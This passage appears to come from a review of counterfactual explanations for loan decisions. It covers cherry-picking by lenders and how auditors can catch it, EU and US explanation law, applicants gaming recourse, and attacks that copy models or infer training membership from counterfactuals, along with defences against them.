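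Making an unfair model look fair in this way is a form of fairwashing. In the older form, the provider publishes a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the real one, and picks one that looks fair from many that imitate it about equally well. Hinns and colleagues report that auditors can check whether the surrogate is less accurate for some groups than for others, but that this can't expose every case. An auditor can at least look for the decisions a surrogate gets wrong, whereas a cherry-picked counterfactual is true, so running it through the model only confirms it.

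### What can an auditor detect?

Hinns and colleagues consider three levels of auditor access. With full access, the auditor has the provider's code, data, models, seeds and stated criterion, and can rerun everything. The researchers tested this on census data with a random forest and DiCE's random search, using ten seeds per person. Their imaginary provider avoided every counterfactual that changed sex, relationship or marital status.

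Checking ten people was enough to expose the provider when it claimed to choose the closest counterfactual. The first ten people did not expose it when it claimed to choose the one with the fewest changes, because another counterfactual with equally few changes was always available. For 8 of the first 100 people, the provider's choice was worse than the best available counterfactual.

This is less discouraging than Hinns and colleagues suggest. If 8% is typical, an auditor who checks ten people at random will miss the manipulation 43% of the time, but one who checks 36 will catch it 95% of the time. A provider that discloses a false but consistent procedure is harder to catch. If it says its search never changes sex, relationship or marital status, every result will match that procedure, however many people the auditor checks.

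An auditor with partial access lacks some of this information, such as the seeds or the model. Hinns and colleagues tested whether such an auditor could recognise a restricted search by the quality of its counterfactuals. They varied the seed of either the model or the search, 50 times each, and ran every version on the same 500 people, with and without the restriction.

In 25 of the 100 pairs, the restricted search changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted one. This can happen because DiCE's random search replaces feature values with those of other people, first one at a time and then several, and stops at the first success. Leaving out some features can lead it to a better answer. Changing the search's random seed affected the results more than changing the model's seed, and switching DiCE methods affected them more than either. An auditor who sees a single average therefore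 can't tell whether the provider restricted the search.

However, these tests used one data set and a method that depends heavily on chance. They also measured only averages of metrics such as distance, plausibility and the number of changes. An auditor could instead count how many of the 500 counterfactuals change sex, relationship or marital status. If none do, although an unrestricted search often changes them, the provider has almost certainly excluded them. The auditor could not infer the motive from this count, because the provider could say that it wanted to give only actionable advice.

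The third level is access to the explanations alone, for example when refused applicants pool their letters. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable here if the provider could have used any model, method and criterion. If an auditor can list the alternatives, finding one better counterfactual proves cherry-picking, but ruling it out still requires checking them all.

Knowing the type of model helps a little. Suppose a lender claims to use a weighted sum of income and gender. One letter tells a woman that she would have got the loan with an income above 50,000, and another tells a man that he would have got it with an income below 50,000. In a weighted sum, more income either helps everyone or hurts everyone, so the two letters can't come from the same model. Hinns and colleagues generalise this with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of models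 can classify in every possible way. For weighted sums of two features it is three. If the letters together imply a pattern that the claimed family can't produce, the lender has misdescribed its procedure. Banks often use simple scorecards by custom, but the law doesn't require them to.

### Does the law say which counterfactual to show?

European and American law both require lenders to explain refusals, but neither specifies which counterfactual they must show.

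The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that the company must explain how it really reached its decision, clearly enough for the customer to see what it did with their data, and that handing over the algorithm is not enough, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

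The court added that it "could in particular be appropriate" to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. The court came close to recommending counterfactual explanations, but it did not require them or say which data to vary.

The judgment may still restrict what a provider can leave out. A lender that used gender but mentioned only employment would hardly have helped the applicant understand which of her data it used, even if its counterfactual was true. If the lender claims a trade secret, it must still give the information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the applicant may see.

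Consumer lenders in the EU must also follow the new Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, explains that Article 18(8) gives consumers a right to a clear and comprehensible explanation of how the lender assessed them, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effects on the decision. The right applies whenever automated processing was involved, while the GDPR refers to decisions based solely on it.

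Górski finds the required content "anything but clear". Under the similar wording of the GDPR, a Dutch appeals court ruled in 2023 that a company had to disclose only the general weights of its factors. An applicant can't learn from general weights what would have changed the decision. An adviser to the Court of Justice had argued in another credit-scoring case that people should also get the reasons for their own result, and the 2025 judgment points in that direction.

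For decisions based on high-risk AI systems, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act requires "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Górski argues that it does not apply to credit scoring, because Article 86(3) limits it to cases where no other EU law provides a right to an explanation. The directive is therefore likely to matter more for consumer loans. Article 86 doesn't mention counterfactuals, but where it applies, a lender that concealed a main element of its decision would breach it.

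In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give specific reasons for a refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew its circulars on the subject on 12 May 2025, but the duty remains in force. A notice can satisfy the rule without containing a counterfactual. For example, it can give "length of employment" as a reason without telling our applicant that she needs 2 more years.

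### Which remedies would work?

Hinns and colleagues conclude that limiting the provider's choices in advance is more promising than looking for cherry-picking afterwards. A provider should disclose its models, methods, settings, criterion and seeds. It should also state how long the search runs, preferably as a number of steps, because a faster computer completes more steps in the same time.

The provider has to make such a disclosure to an auditor before it explains its first refusal. Otherwise it can still choose the criterion that suits it. Even with early disclosure, the provider could first try several procedures on old cases and then commit to the one that reveals least. A common standard for the whole banking sector, which Hinns and colleagues recommend, would prevent this. But no single measure of how difficult a change is suits every applicant, so the standard counterfactual would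 often be poor advice. A lender could show it first and then add more useful suggestions.

A provider that records its seed can still control which counterfactual it shows if it can pick the seed. Suppose a random search returns a counterfactual that changes gender in 80% of runs. A provider that tries ten seeds then has an 89% chance of finding at least one that doesn't change gender. It can report that seed truthfully, and the auditor will get the same result. Hinns and colleagues therefore suggest that the provider declare sets of seeds in advance. A lender could also derive the seed from the application number, or use an exact solver, which needs no seed to find the closest counterfactual.

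Showing more than one counterfactual would also reduce the provider's power. But a provider can leave a counterfactual it wants to hide off a short list, and Brughmans and colleagues warn that a complete list could overwhelm applicants and reveal the model to competitors. They prefer that providers document how they arrived at their explanations and submit the documentation to a third party for review.

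None of these measures would reveal the secret bonus to our applicant if the standard procedure excluded gender. The law would also have to require a separate test of sensitive features. The simplest test changes only her gender and runs the model again. This would reveal a bonus of 0.8 points but would miss one of 0.4 points, because she would still be 0.4 points short as a man and the model would still refuse her.

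A better test calculates how much she would have to change to be approved, first as a woman and then as a man. With the smaller bonus, she needs 2 more years as a woman and 1 more year as a man. The lender could report both figures to her, or at least to an auditor. This test works only if gender is an input to the model. If the model instead penalises career breaks, both calculations give the same answer, and an auditor has to compare how much women and men must change on average.

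Górski proposes a different remedy. He calls technical explanations on their own a "regulatory fiction" and wants lenders to justify their decisions by setting out the facts, the relevant legal and contractual rules, and the reasoning that connects them. Such a justification would probably be easier to contest than a list of weights. But the evidence he cites against technical explanations comes from people who saw the output of LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM (a method that highlights the parts of an input that mattered), not counterfactuals. He also stresses that the reasons people give for a decision often differ from how they reached it. A lender could therefore write a persuasive justification that leaves out gender. This would be harder to check than a counterfactual, which anyone with access to the model can test.

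The most thorough remedy is a model that people can read. If the lender published the loan formula, the bonus for men would appear in it as a third term, and anyone could work out every counterfactual. Goethals and colleagues see no risk of this kind of manipulation for such models at present, though they leave the question for future research. Applicants would still need a plain explanation, since the Court of Justice does not accept the algorithm alone as an explanation. But a consumer group could check whether that explanation left anything out. Publishing a forest of 1,000 trees would help much less, because nobody could find the bonus by reading it.

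## What can applicants and outsiders do with the explanations they receive?

An applicant can use a counterfactual to get approved without becoming more likely to repay. Outsiders who collect enough counterfactuals can copy the lender's model or work out whose records the lender used to train it.

### Getting approved without becoming a better risk

Suppose our applicant learns that she needs 16 thousand more in income, and her brother's firm puts her on its payroll until the loan comes through. Her recorded income reaches 56 thousand and her score reaches zero. Researchers call this gaming, because she is no more likely to repay than before.

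*Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) distinguishes acceptance, where the model's decision changes, from improvement, where the real outcome changes too. In its example, a hospital admits visitors without a recent test if a model predicts that they don't have Covid. Taking cough drops can change the prediction, but getting vaccinated lowers the risk of having Covid. Ordinary counterfactuals and the causal recourse methods described earlier aim only at acceptance, so they may recommend the cough drops.

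Newer methods have the same weakness. *CERBO* (2026), which certifies recourse for tree ensembles, acknowledges that its method can reward changes that game the model. On census data, where the desired prediction is a high income, many of the actions it finds reduce working hours, which is unlikely to raise a person's actual income.

A lender could make its model rely less on features that are easy to game, but these features often predict well, so the model would become less accurate. König and colleagues change the advice instead. Their method, ICR, looks for the action a that solves

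minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(good outcome after a) ≥ γ,

where γ is the required confidence. It recommends only changes to causes of the outcome. Such changes leave the relation between features and outcome intact, provided that the data include all common causes, so an accurate model stays accurate for people who follow the advice. If the model approves anyone above a probability t, it will then accept at least a share

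(γ − t) / (1 − t)

of them. With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, that is 90%.

Suppose staying in a job makes people more likely to repay, exactly as the loan model predicts. After 2 more years, our applicant has a 50% chance of repaying. Under ICR, she would instead need 4.7 more years for a 75% chance (γ = 0.75) or 9.4 for a 95% chance (γ = 0.95), so high confidence requires her to stay in her job much longer.

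König and colleagues tested ICR on four synthetic or partly synthetic data sets. In one, a model estimates programming skill from features such as university degrees and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub. The other methods recommended only changes to people's GitHub profiles, such as more commits (saved code changes), while ICR recommended getting a degree or gaining experience. On the three data sets where gaming was possible, almost nobody who followed the other methods' advice improved. That advice also rarely worked on other models fitted to the same data, whereas ICR's nearly always did. ICR's advice took more effort, and the tests assumed correct causal knowledge, which lenders seldom have.

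The distinction also matters for lenders that promise to approve applicants who follow their advice. König and colleagues call a guarantee for advice that doesn't improve the outcome (here, repayment) "a binding commitment to misclassification". A lender could limit its promise to changes that it believes make repayment more likely, and exclude income from a relative's firm.

### Choosing explanations for people who respond to them

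A lender can also choose its explanations based on how it expects applicants to respond. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2020), in *Decisions, Counterfactual Explanations and Strategic Behavior*, model this as a game in which the lender moves first, preparing a list of at most k counterfactuals and showing each refused applicant one of them. The applicant then makes the suggested change if the loan is worth the effort.

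Suppose our applicant would make a change of up to 1.5, in units of spread, to get the loan. An ordinary search would suggest 2 more years, a change of 1.0. The lender does better by suggesting 3, because she will still follow the advice and her chance of repaying rises to 60% instead of 50%. Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez argue that the larger change also serves her long-term interests, but that is harder to accept if she needs the loan soon.

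Finding the most profitable list is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. A greedy method, which keeps adding the counterfactual that raises expected profit most, guarantees at least 63% of the best possible profit. In tests on loan and credit card data, it was more profitable than giving people the counterfactuals that were easiest for them to reach. But on the credit card data, its list contained nothing for people over 60 until the researchers set a quota for each age group.

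The lender can earn still more by choosing whom to approve and what to list together, but this can hurt people who already qualify. Someone with 40 thousand and 6 years has a 60% chance of repaying, so the loan model approves them. If the list includes 40 thousand and 8 years, which raises the chance to 77%, the lender earns more by refusing this person and suggesting they wait 2 years.

Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez assume that people with the same features are equally likely to repay a loan, however they acquired those features. Their model therefore covers applicants who put in effort to qualify, but not those who game the lender.

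### Does offering recourse make decisions less accurate?

*The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) compares a classifier's error rate with and without recourse in two extreme cases. In the compliant case, people who change their features become as likely to repay as others with those features. In the defiant case, their chance of repaying stays the same, whether they are gaming the model or following the advice in good faith.

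If f is our applicant's true chance of repaying, waiting 2 more years has these effects:

| | Before | After, compliant | After, defiant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that she repays | 31% | 50% | 31% |
| Decision | refuse | approve | approve |
| Chance that the decision is wrong | 31% | 50% | 69% |

The lender is more likely to be wrong in both cases. Fokkema and colleagues prove that this holds in general for the most accurate possible classifier if the advice takes people to the decision boundary, where the outcome is most uncertain. In an example with two overlapping groups of points, the error rate rises from about 12% to 31% in the compliant case and to 50% in the defiant case.

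For less accurate classifiers, the result depends on who follows the advice. In the defiant case, errors rise or stay the same exactly when at least half of the followers would have had the bad outcome anyway. In the compliant case, this share must be at least 50% plus a margin that depends on how far the true probability at the boundary is from 50%. A reasonably accurate classifier meets both conditions.

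Tests on real data mostly agree. On census data, the average error rate rose in 28 of 30 combinations of classifier and recourse method, although some of the increases were within the margin of error. With logistic regression and Wachter's algorithm, the rate rose from 21% to 30%. For one tree ensemble, it fell from 15% to 5%. On a credit data set in which only 7% of people had the bad outcome, recourse may have reduced errors, but the estimates were too noisy to tell. No data set records what happens to people after they follow advice, so Fokkema and colleagues estimated the outcomes with a separate model.

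A lender that expects people to follow its advice can undo the effect by becoming stricter. If everyone within 2 years of approval will wait, the lender can change the constant in its formula from −4 to −4.8. The same people still get loans, but those who used to barely qualify have to wait first. This only creates extra work in the defiant case, but it reduces errors in the compliant case because some borrowers become safer before they get the loan.

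Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is not reliably beneficial and needs rethinking. The defiant case supports this strongly, but the compliant case is less convincing because its result depends on advice that stops at or near the boundary. If our applicant waits 4 more years, her chance of repaying is 69%, so the chance of a wrong decision is 31%, the same as before. Any longer wait reduces it. ROAR's 4.1 years and ICR's 9.4 would both do so, though only because they require more of her.

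Second, the error rate counts a correct refusal as a success, although the refusal earns the lender nothing and leaves the applicant without a loan. If the lender breaks even at a 50% chance of repayment, it loses nothing on average by approving an applicant at the boundary. She gets the loan but also takes on the risk of default. Fokkema and colleagues acknowledge that measuring loss separately for users and lenders might lead to different conclusions.

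Later work has concentrated on gaming. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) finds that recourse that ignores causes can encourage people to game the model, for example by opening dummy credit card accounts, and that this makes the model less accurate. Accounting for causes reduced the incentive to game on real and partly synthetic credit data. *To Give or Not to Give?* (2025) describes a natural tension between offering recourse and preventing people from exploiting the system, and studies what happens when decision makers withhold recourse to prevent exploitation.

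Gaming can also spoil the advice for honest applicants. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (2025) calls advice performatively valid if it still works after the lender has refitted its model to people who followed it. If many applicants overstate their incomes, reported income predicts repayment less well and the refitted model gives it less weight. An applicant who really raised her income, as the lender advised, may then get another refusal.

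### Copying the model

An ordinary refusal shows only that the applicant is somewhere below the decision boundary, while a counterfactual shows roughly where the boundary is. Suppose our applicant learns that she would qualify with 56 thousand and 3 years, or with 40 thousand and 5 years. If she knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, she can draw a straight line through the two points:

income + 8 × years employed = 80.

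This is the lender's whole decision rule, and it correctly predicts the decision for every other applicant. Without counterfactuals, she could narrow down the boundary by submitting invented applications. Finding just the first point to within 1,000 euros, in a range from 40,000 to 200,000, would take eight applications.

One counterfactual is enough if it minimises straight-line distance. Dissanayake and Dutta (2024), in *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations*, prove that the line from x to such a counterfactual always meets a smooth boundary at a right angle. For a linear model, this gives the direction of the entire boundary, so an outsider needs only a single refusal. If the model refuses a share v of all possible inputs, n random queries copy it with probability

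1 − (1 − v)ⁿ.

With v = 0.3, five queries succeed 83% of the time.

Curved boundaries take more queries to copy. If the approved region is smooth and convex and there are d features, the copy's error after n queries shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)) when n is large. With two features, doubling the number of queries cuts the error to a quarter, but with 21 features, halving the error takes about a thousand times as many queries.

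In practice, outsiders train a copy by machine learning. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, sent cases to a neural network, collected one DiCE counterfactual per case, and trained a second network on both. They measured fidelity, the share of test cases in which the copy and the original agree. When they drew their queries from the same population as the training data, they got these results:

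| Data | 100 queries | 250 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 89% | 92% | 94–95% |
| COMPAS | 87–89% | 90–91% | 92–94% |
| Credit card defaults | 97% | 98% | 98–99% |

Knowing the original network's architecture made little difference. With no knowledge of the population, fidelity on the census data after 1,000 queries was only 84% to 86%.

Aïvodji and colleagues also trained a copy on 8,059 census cases without counterfactuals and report a fidelity of only 81%. This comparison probably exaggerates the value of counterfactuals. The copy predicted the true outcome 76% of the time, about what a model would achieve by predicting a low income for everyone. The corresponding copy on the credit card data has the same problem but still reached a fidelity of 88.5%, which makes the 98% in the table less impressive.

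Treating counterfactuals as ordinary approved cases also distorts an outsider's copy of the lender's model. Given a refusal at 3 years and an approval at 5, a training program tends to put the boundary halfway, at 4, although the lender requires 5. Lenders make this worse by explaining only refusals. If they also explained approvals, an outsider could ask for the counterfactual of a counterfactual and narrow down the boundary from both sides.

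Dissanayake and Dutta correct the distortion by training the copy to output at least 0.5 for each counterfactual, without penalizing higher outputs. With 400 queries, this raised fidelity on four data sets from 89–92% to 94–99%.

Zhao, Krieger and colleagues (2026), in *RECAST*, consider outsiders who have a fixed set of decisions and counterfactuals and can't send more queries. RECAST summarises each class by a prototype, here a distribution of points, pulls both prototypes towards the counterfactuals, and then assigns each new case to the nearer prototype. The table shows fidelity for copies of neural networks, with 100 cases from each class and counterfactuals for the refused ones.

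| Data | Counterfactuals as ordinary cases | Dissanayake and Dutta's method | RECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.80 | 0.84 | **0.91** |
| COMPAS | 0.42 | 0.77 | **0.86** |
| Home-equity credit | 0.43 | 0.64 | **0.70** |
| California housing | 0.46 | **0.72** | 0.71 |

RECAST did best on three of the four data sets, but the absolute figures are hard to trust. On the home-equity data, Dissanayake and Dutta report fidelities of at least 91% for both older methods with 100 queries, whereas Zhao and colleagues measured 43% and 64%. The two studies used different networks and samples, so it remains uncertain how easily an outsider can copy a particular lender's model. With enough labelled cases, having counterfactuals no longer gives an advantage.

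### Copies in the public interest

Zhao and colleagues present RECAST as a tool for outside auditors. An auditor can use it to copy a lender's model and compare the copy's scores for men and women without the lender's cooperation. In the paper's tests, RECAST's copies reproduced the original model's differences between groups more faithfully than copies made with other methods.

A copy could expose the secret bonus of 0.8 points for men from the last section. Suppose a man with 30 thousand and 3 years learns that he needs 4.25 years. A consumer group that already has our applicant's two counterfactuals can put his numbers into her formula:

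30 + 8 × 4.25 = 64.

Women need an income of 80 thousand. The difference of 16 thousand is worth 0.8 points, so the group has found the bonus, although none of the explanations mentions gender. This works well here because the formula is linear. A copy of a complex model that disagrees with the original in 10% to 30% of cases can justify an investigation, but it can't prove discrimination.

Dissanayake and Dutta point out that an applicant with a copy of the model could also check their chances privately, which helps when each formal application lowers their credit score.

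### What protection from copying costs

A lender that regards its model as a trade secret could limit the number of queries per person or watch for suspicious patterns. Aïvodji and colleagues doubt that this would work, because their attack needs few queries, doesn't adapt them to earlier answers, and could spread them over many accounts. Refused applicants could also pool their letters without any of them exceeding the limit.

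Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez instead limit the number of different counterfactuals, partly to prevent copying. In the extreme case, the lender could tell everyone to reach 50 thousand and 5 years. This would reveal only one approved point, which isn't on the boundary, but it would double the change our applicant has to make, from 1.0 to 2.0.

Adding noise has a similar drawback. If the lender moves counterfactuals at random in both directions, some will land on the wrong side of the boundary, and applicants who follow them will be refused again. If it only adds a random amount between 0 and 1 year, our applicant waits 2.5 years on average instead of 2. An outsider with many letters could still estimate the boundary from the lowest requirements in them.

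Moving counterfactuals further into the approved region doesn't necessarily protect a lender's model from being copied either. On the home-equity data, Dissanayake and Dutta's copies reached 92% fidelity after 100 queries with ROAR's robust counterfactuals, compared with 95% with the closest ones. With C-CHVAE, which searches a compressed space, fidelity was only 80%. But Zhao and colleagues reached 92% with C-CHVAE on census data, so a lender can't rely on that method.

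### Who was in the training data?

In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data. If the data came from a lender, this could reveal that the person has borrowed money, and if it came from a hospital, that they have been a patient.

*On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (Pawelczyk, Lakkaraju and Neel, 2022) describes an attack that uses the distance from a person's data to the counterfactual to guess whether that person was in the training data. Training tends to push the decision boundary away from the training cases, so their counterfactuals should be unusually far away. The simplest version of the attack guesses that a person was in the training data whenever the distance exceeds a threshold.

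A stronger version compares the distance with what would be normal for the same person:

1. The attacker trains many shadow models, which imitate the lender's model, on similar data that don't include the person.
2. The attacker computes the person's counterfactual distance under each shadow model.
3. If the distance under the lender's model is far outside this range, the attacker guesses "member".

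Suppose our applicant's typical distance in the shadow models is 1.0, and one standard deviation corresponds to a factor of 1.2. If the lender's counterfactual is at a distance of 1.6, the attacker has good reason to suspect that the applicant was in the training data, because only about 1 in 200 non-members would have a distance that large.

*Quantifying the Privacy of Counterfactuals by Leveraging Membership Inference Attacks* (Babaei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retests this attack and adds one that needs no access to the model. The attacker has only other people's counterfactuals and a sample from the same population. The new attack combines six tests developed for synthetic data, one of which counts how many counterfactuals lie close to the target person. Query limits don't stop the new attack, because the attacker sends no queries.

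The table shows how often each attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.50. The ranges cover different counterfactual methods.

| Data | Shadow models, 2022 | Shadow models, 2026 retest | No model access, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 0.50–0.51 | 0.49–0.50 | 0.51 |
| Newer census income | not tested | 0.50–0.51 | 0.51 |
| Home-equity credit | 0.50–0.68 | 0.47–0.48 | 0.49–0.53 |
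| COMPAS | not tested | 0.50–0.65 | 0.60–0.69 |

Most of these results are close to chance. In both papers' pseudocode, large distances indicate non-membership, the reverse of the reasoning above, but reversing a result of 0.47 gives only 0.53. The clearest success in 2022 was on home-equity data with C-CHVAE, where the attack identified 5.1% of members at a false alarm rate of 1%, about five times as many as guessing would. Members' counterfactuals there were unusually close rather than far, so Pawelczyk and colleagues reversed the threshold. A real attacker would have to know in advance which direction to use.

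The attacks worked much better on synthetic data with hundreds or thousands of features. Lenders' data usually has far fewer, so the present risk to borrowers seems modest. The risk is probably greatest for small data sets such as COMPAS, where the model can memorise more about each case. Babaei and colleagues conclude that realistic counterfactuals are the most vulnerable, but their highest figure, 0.69, is for Wachter's algorithm, which isn't designed to produce realistic ones.

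Differential privacy offers a guarantee. It adds randomness so that including or leaving out any one person's record hardly changes the probability of any result. A parameter ε sets how much the probabilities may change. Pawelczyk and colleagues show that, if the process that produces the counterfactuals satisfies this condition, an attacker's accuracy, averaged over members and non-members, is at most

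1/2 + (1 − e^(−ε)) / 2.

With ε = 0.1, this is 55%, but with ε = 1 it is 82%, so ε = 1 gives little protection. A smaller ε requires more randomness, which makes the model less accurate and can move the boundary further from refused applicants, so that recourse takes more effort.

### Real records as counterfactuals

Some methods, such as FACE and the nearest-training-sample method, reveal training data directly because they return a real past customer's record as the counterfactual. Suppose our applicant's letter describes a dentist in a small village who has 6 years in the job and an income of 36 thousand. If the village has only one dentist, anyone who reads the letter and knows the dentist learns their income and that they have borrowed from this lender. Researchers call this a linkage attack.

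Babaei and colleagues counted how many training records exactly matched each counterfactual. With DiCE's k-d tree search, which also looks up stored cases, the average was 1.01 on the newer census data, so a counterfactual nearly always matched exactly one record. The average was 3.5 on COMPAS, where several people share the same values and each is therefore somewhat harder to identify. NICE, a method that copies values from the nearest real case until the decision changes, averaged 0.11 matches on the newer census data and 0.76 on the older. The gradient-based methods produced almost no matches.

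One defence is k-anonymity, which requires every published counterfactual to fit at least k people. The lender can achieve this by giving ranges instead of exact values, but the advice may then fail. If the lender replaces the dentist's record with "30 to 45 thousand and 5 to 7 years", an applicant who reaches 30 thousand and 5 years still scores −0.5. *Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) tested this defence with k = 2. The defence usually protected sensitive features better, but it made many of the counterfactuals invalid and did not stop a related attack that matches records against data on the wider population.

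A lender can avoid most of this trade-off by generating counterfactuals with a gradient method or an exact solver and checking each one against its customer records before sending it. If a counterfactual matches a single customer, the lender can ask the applicant for slightly more income or employment. This approach doesn't guarantee that someone with exactly those features exists, but the applicant only needs to know that the model would approve her.
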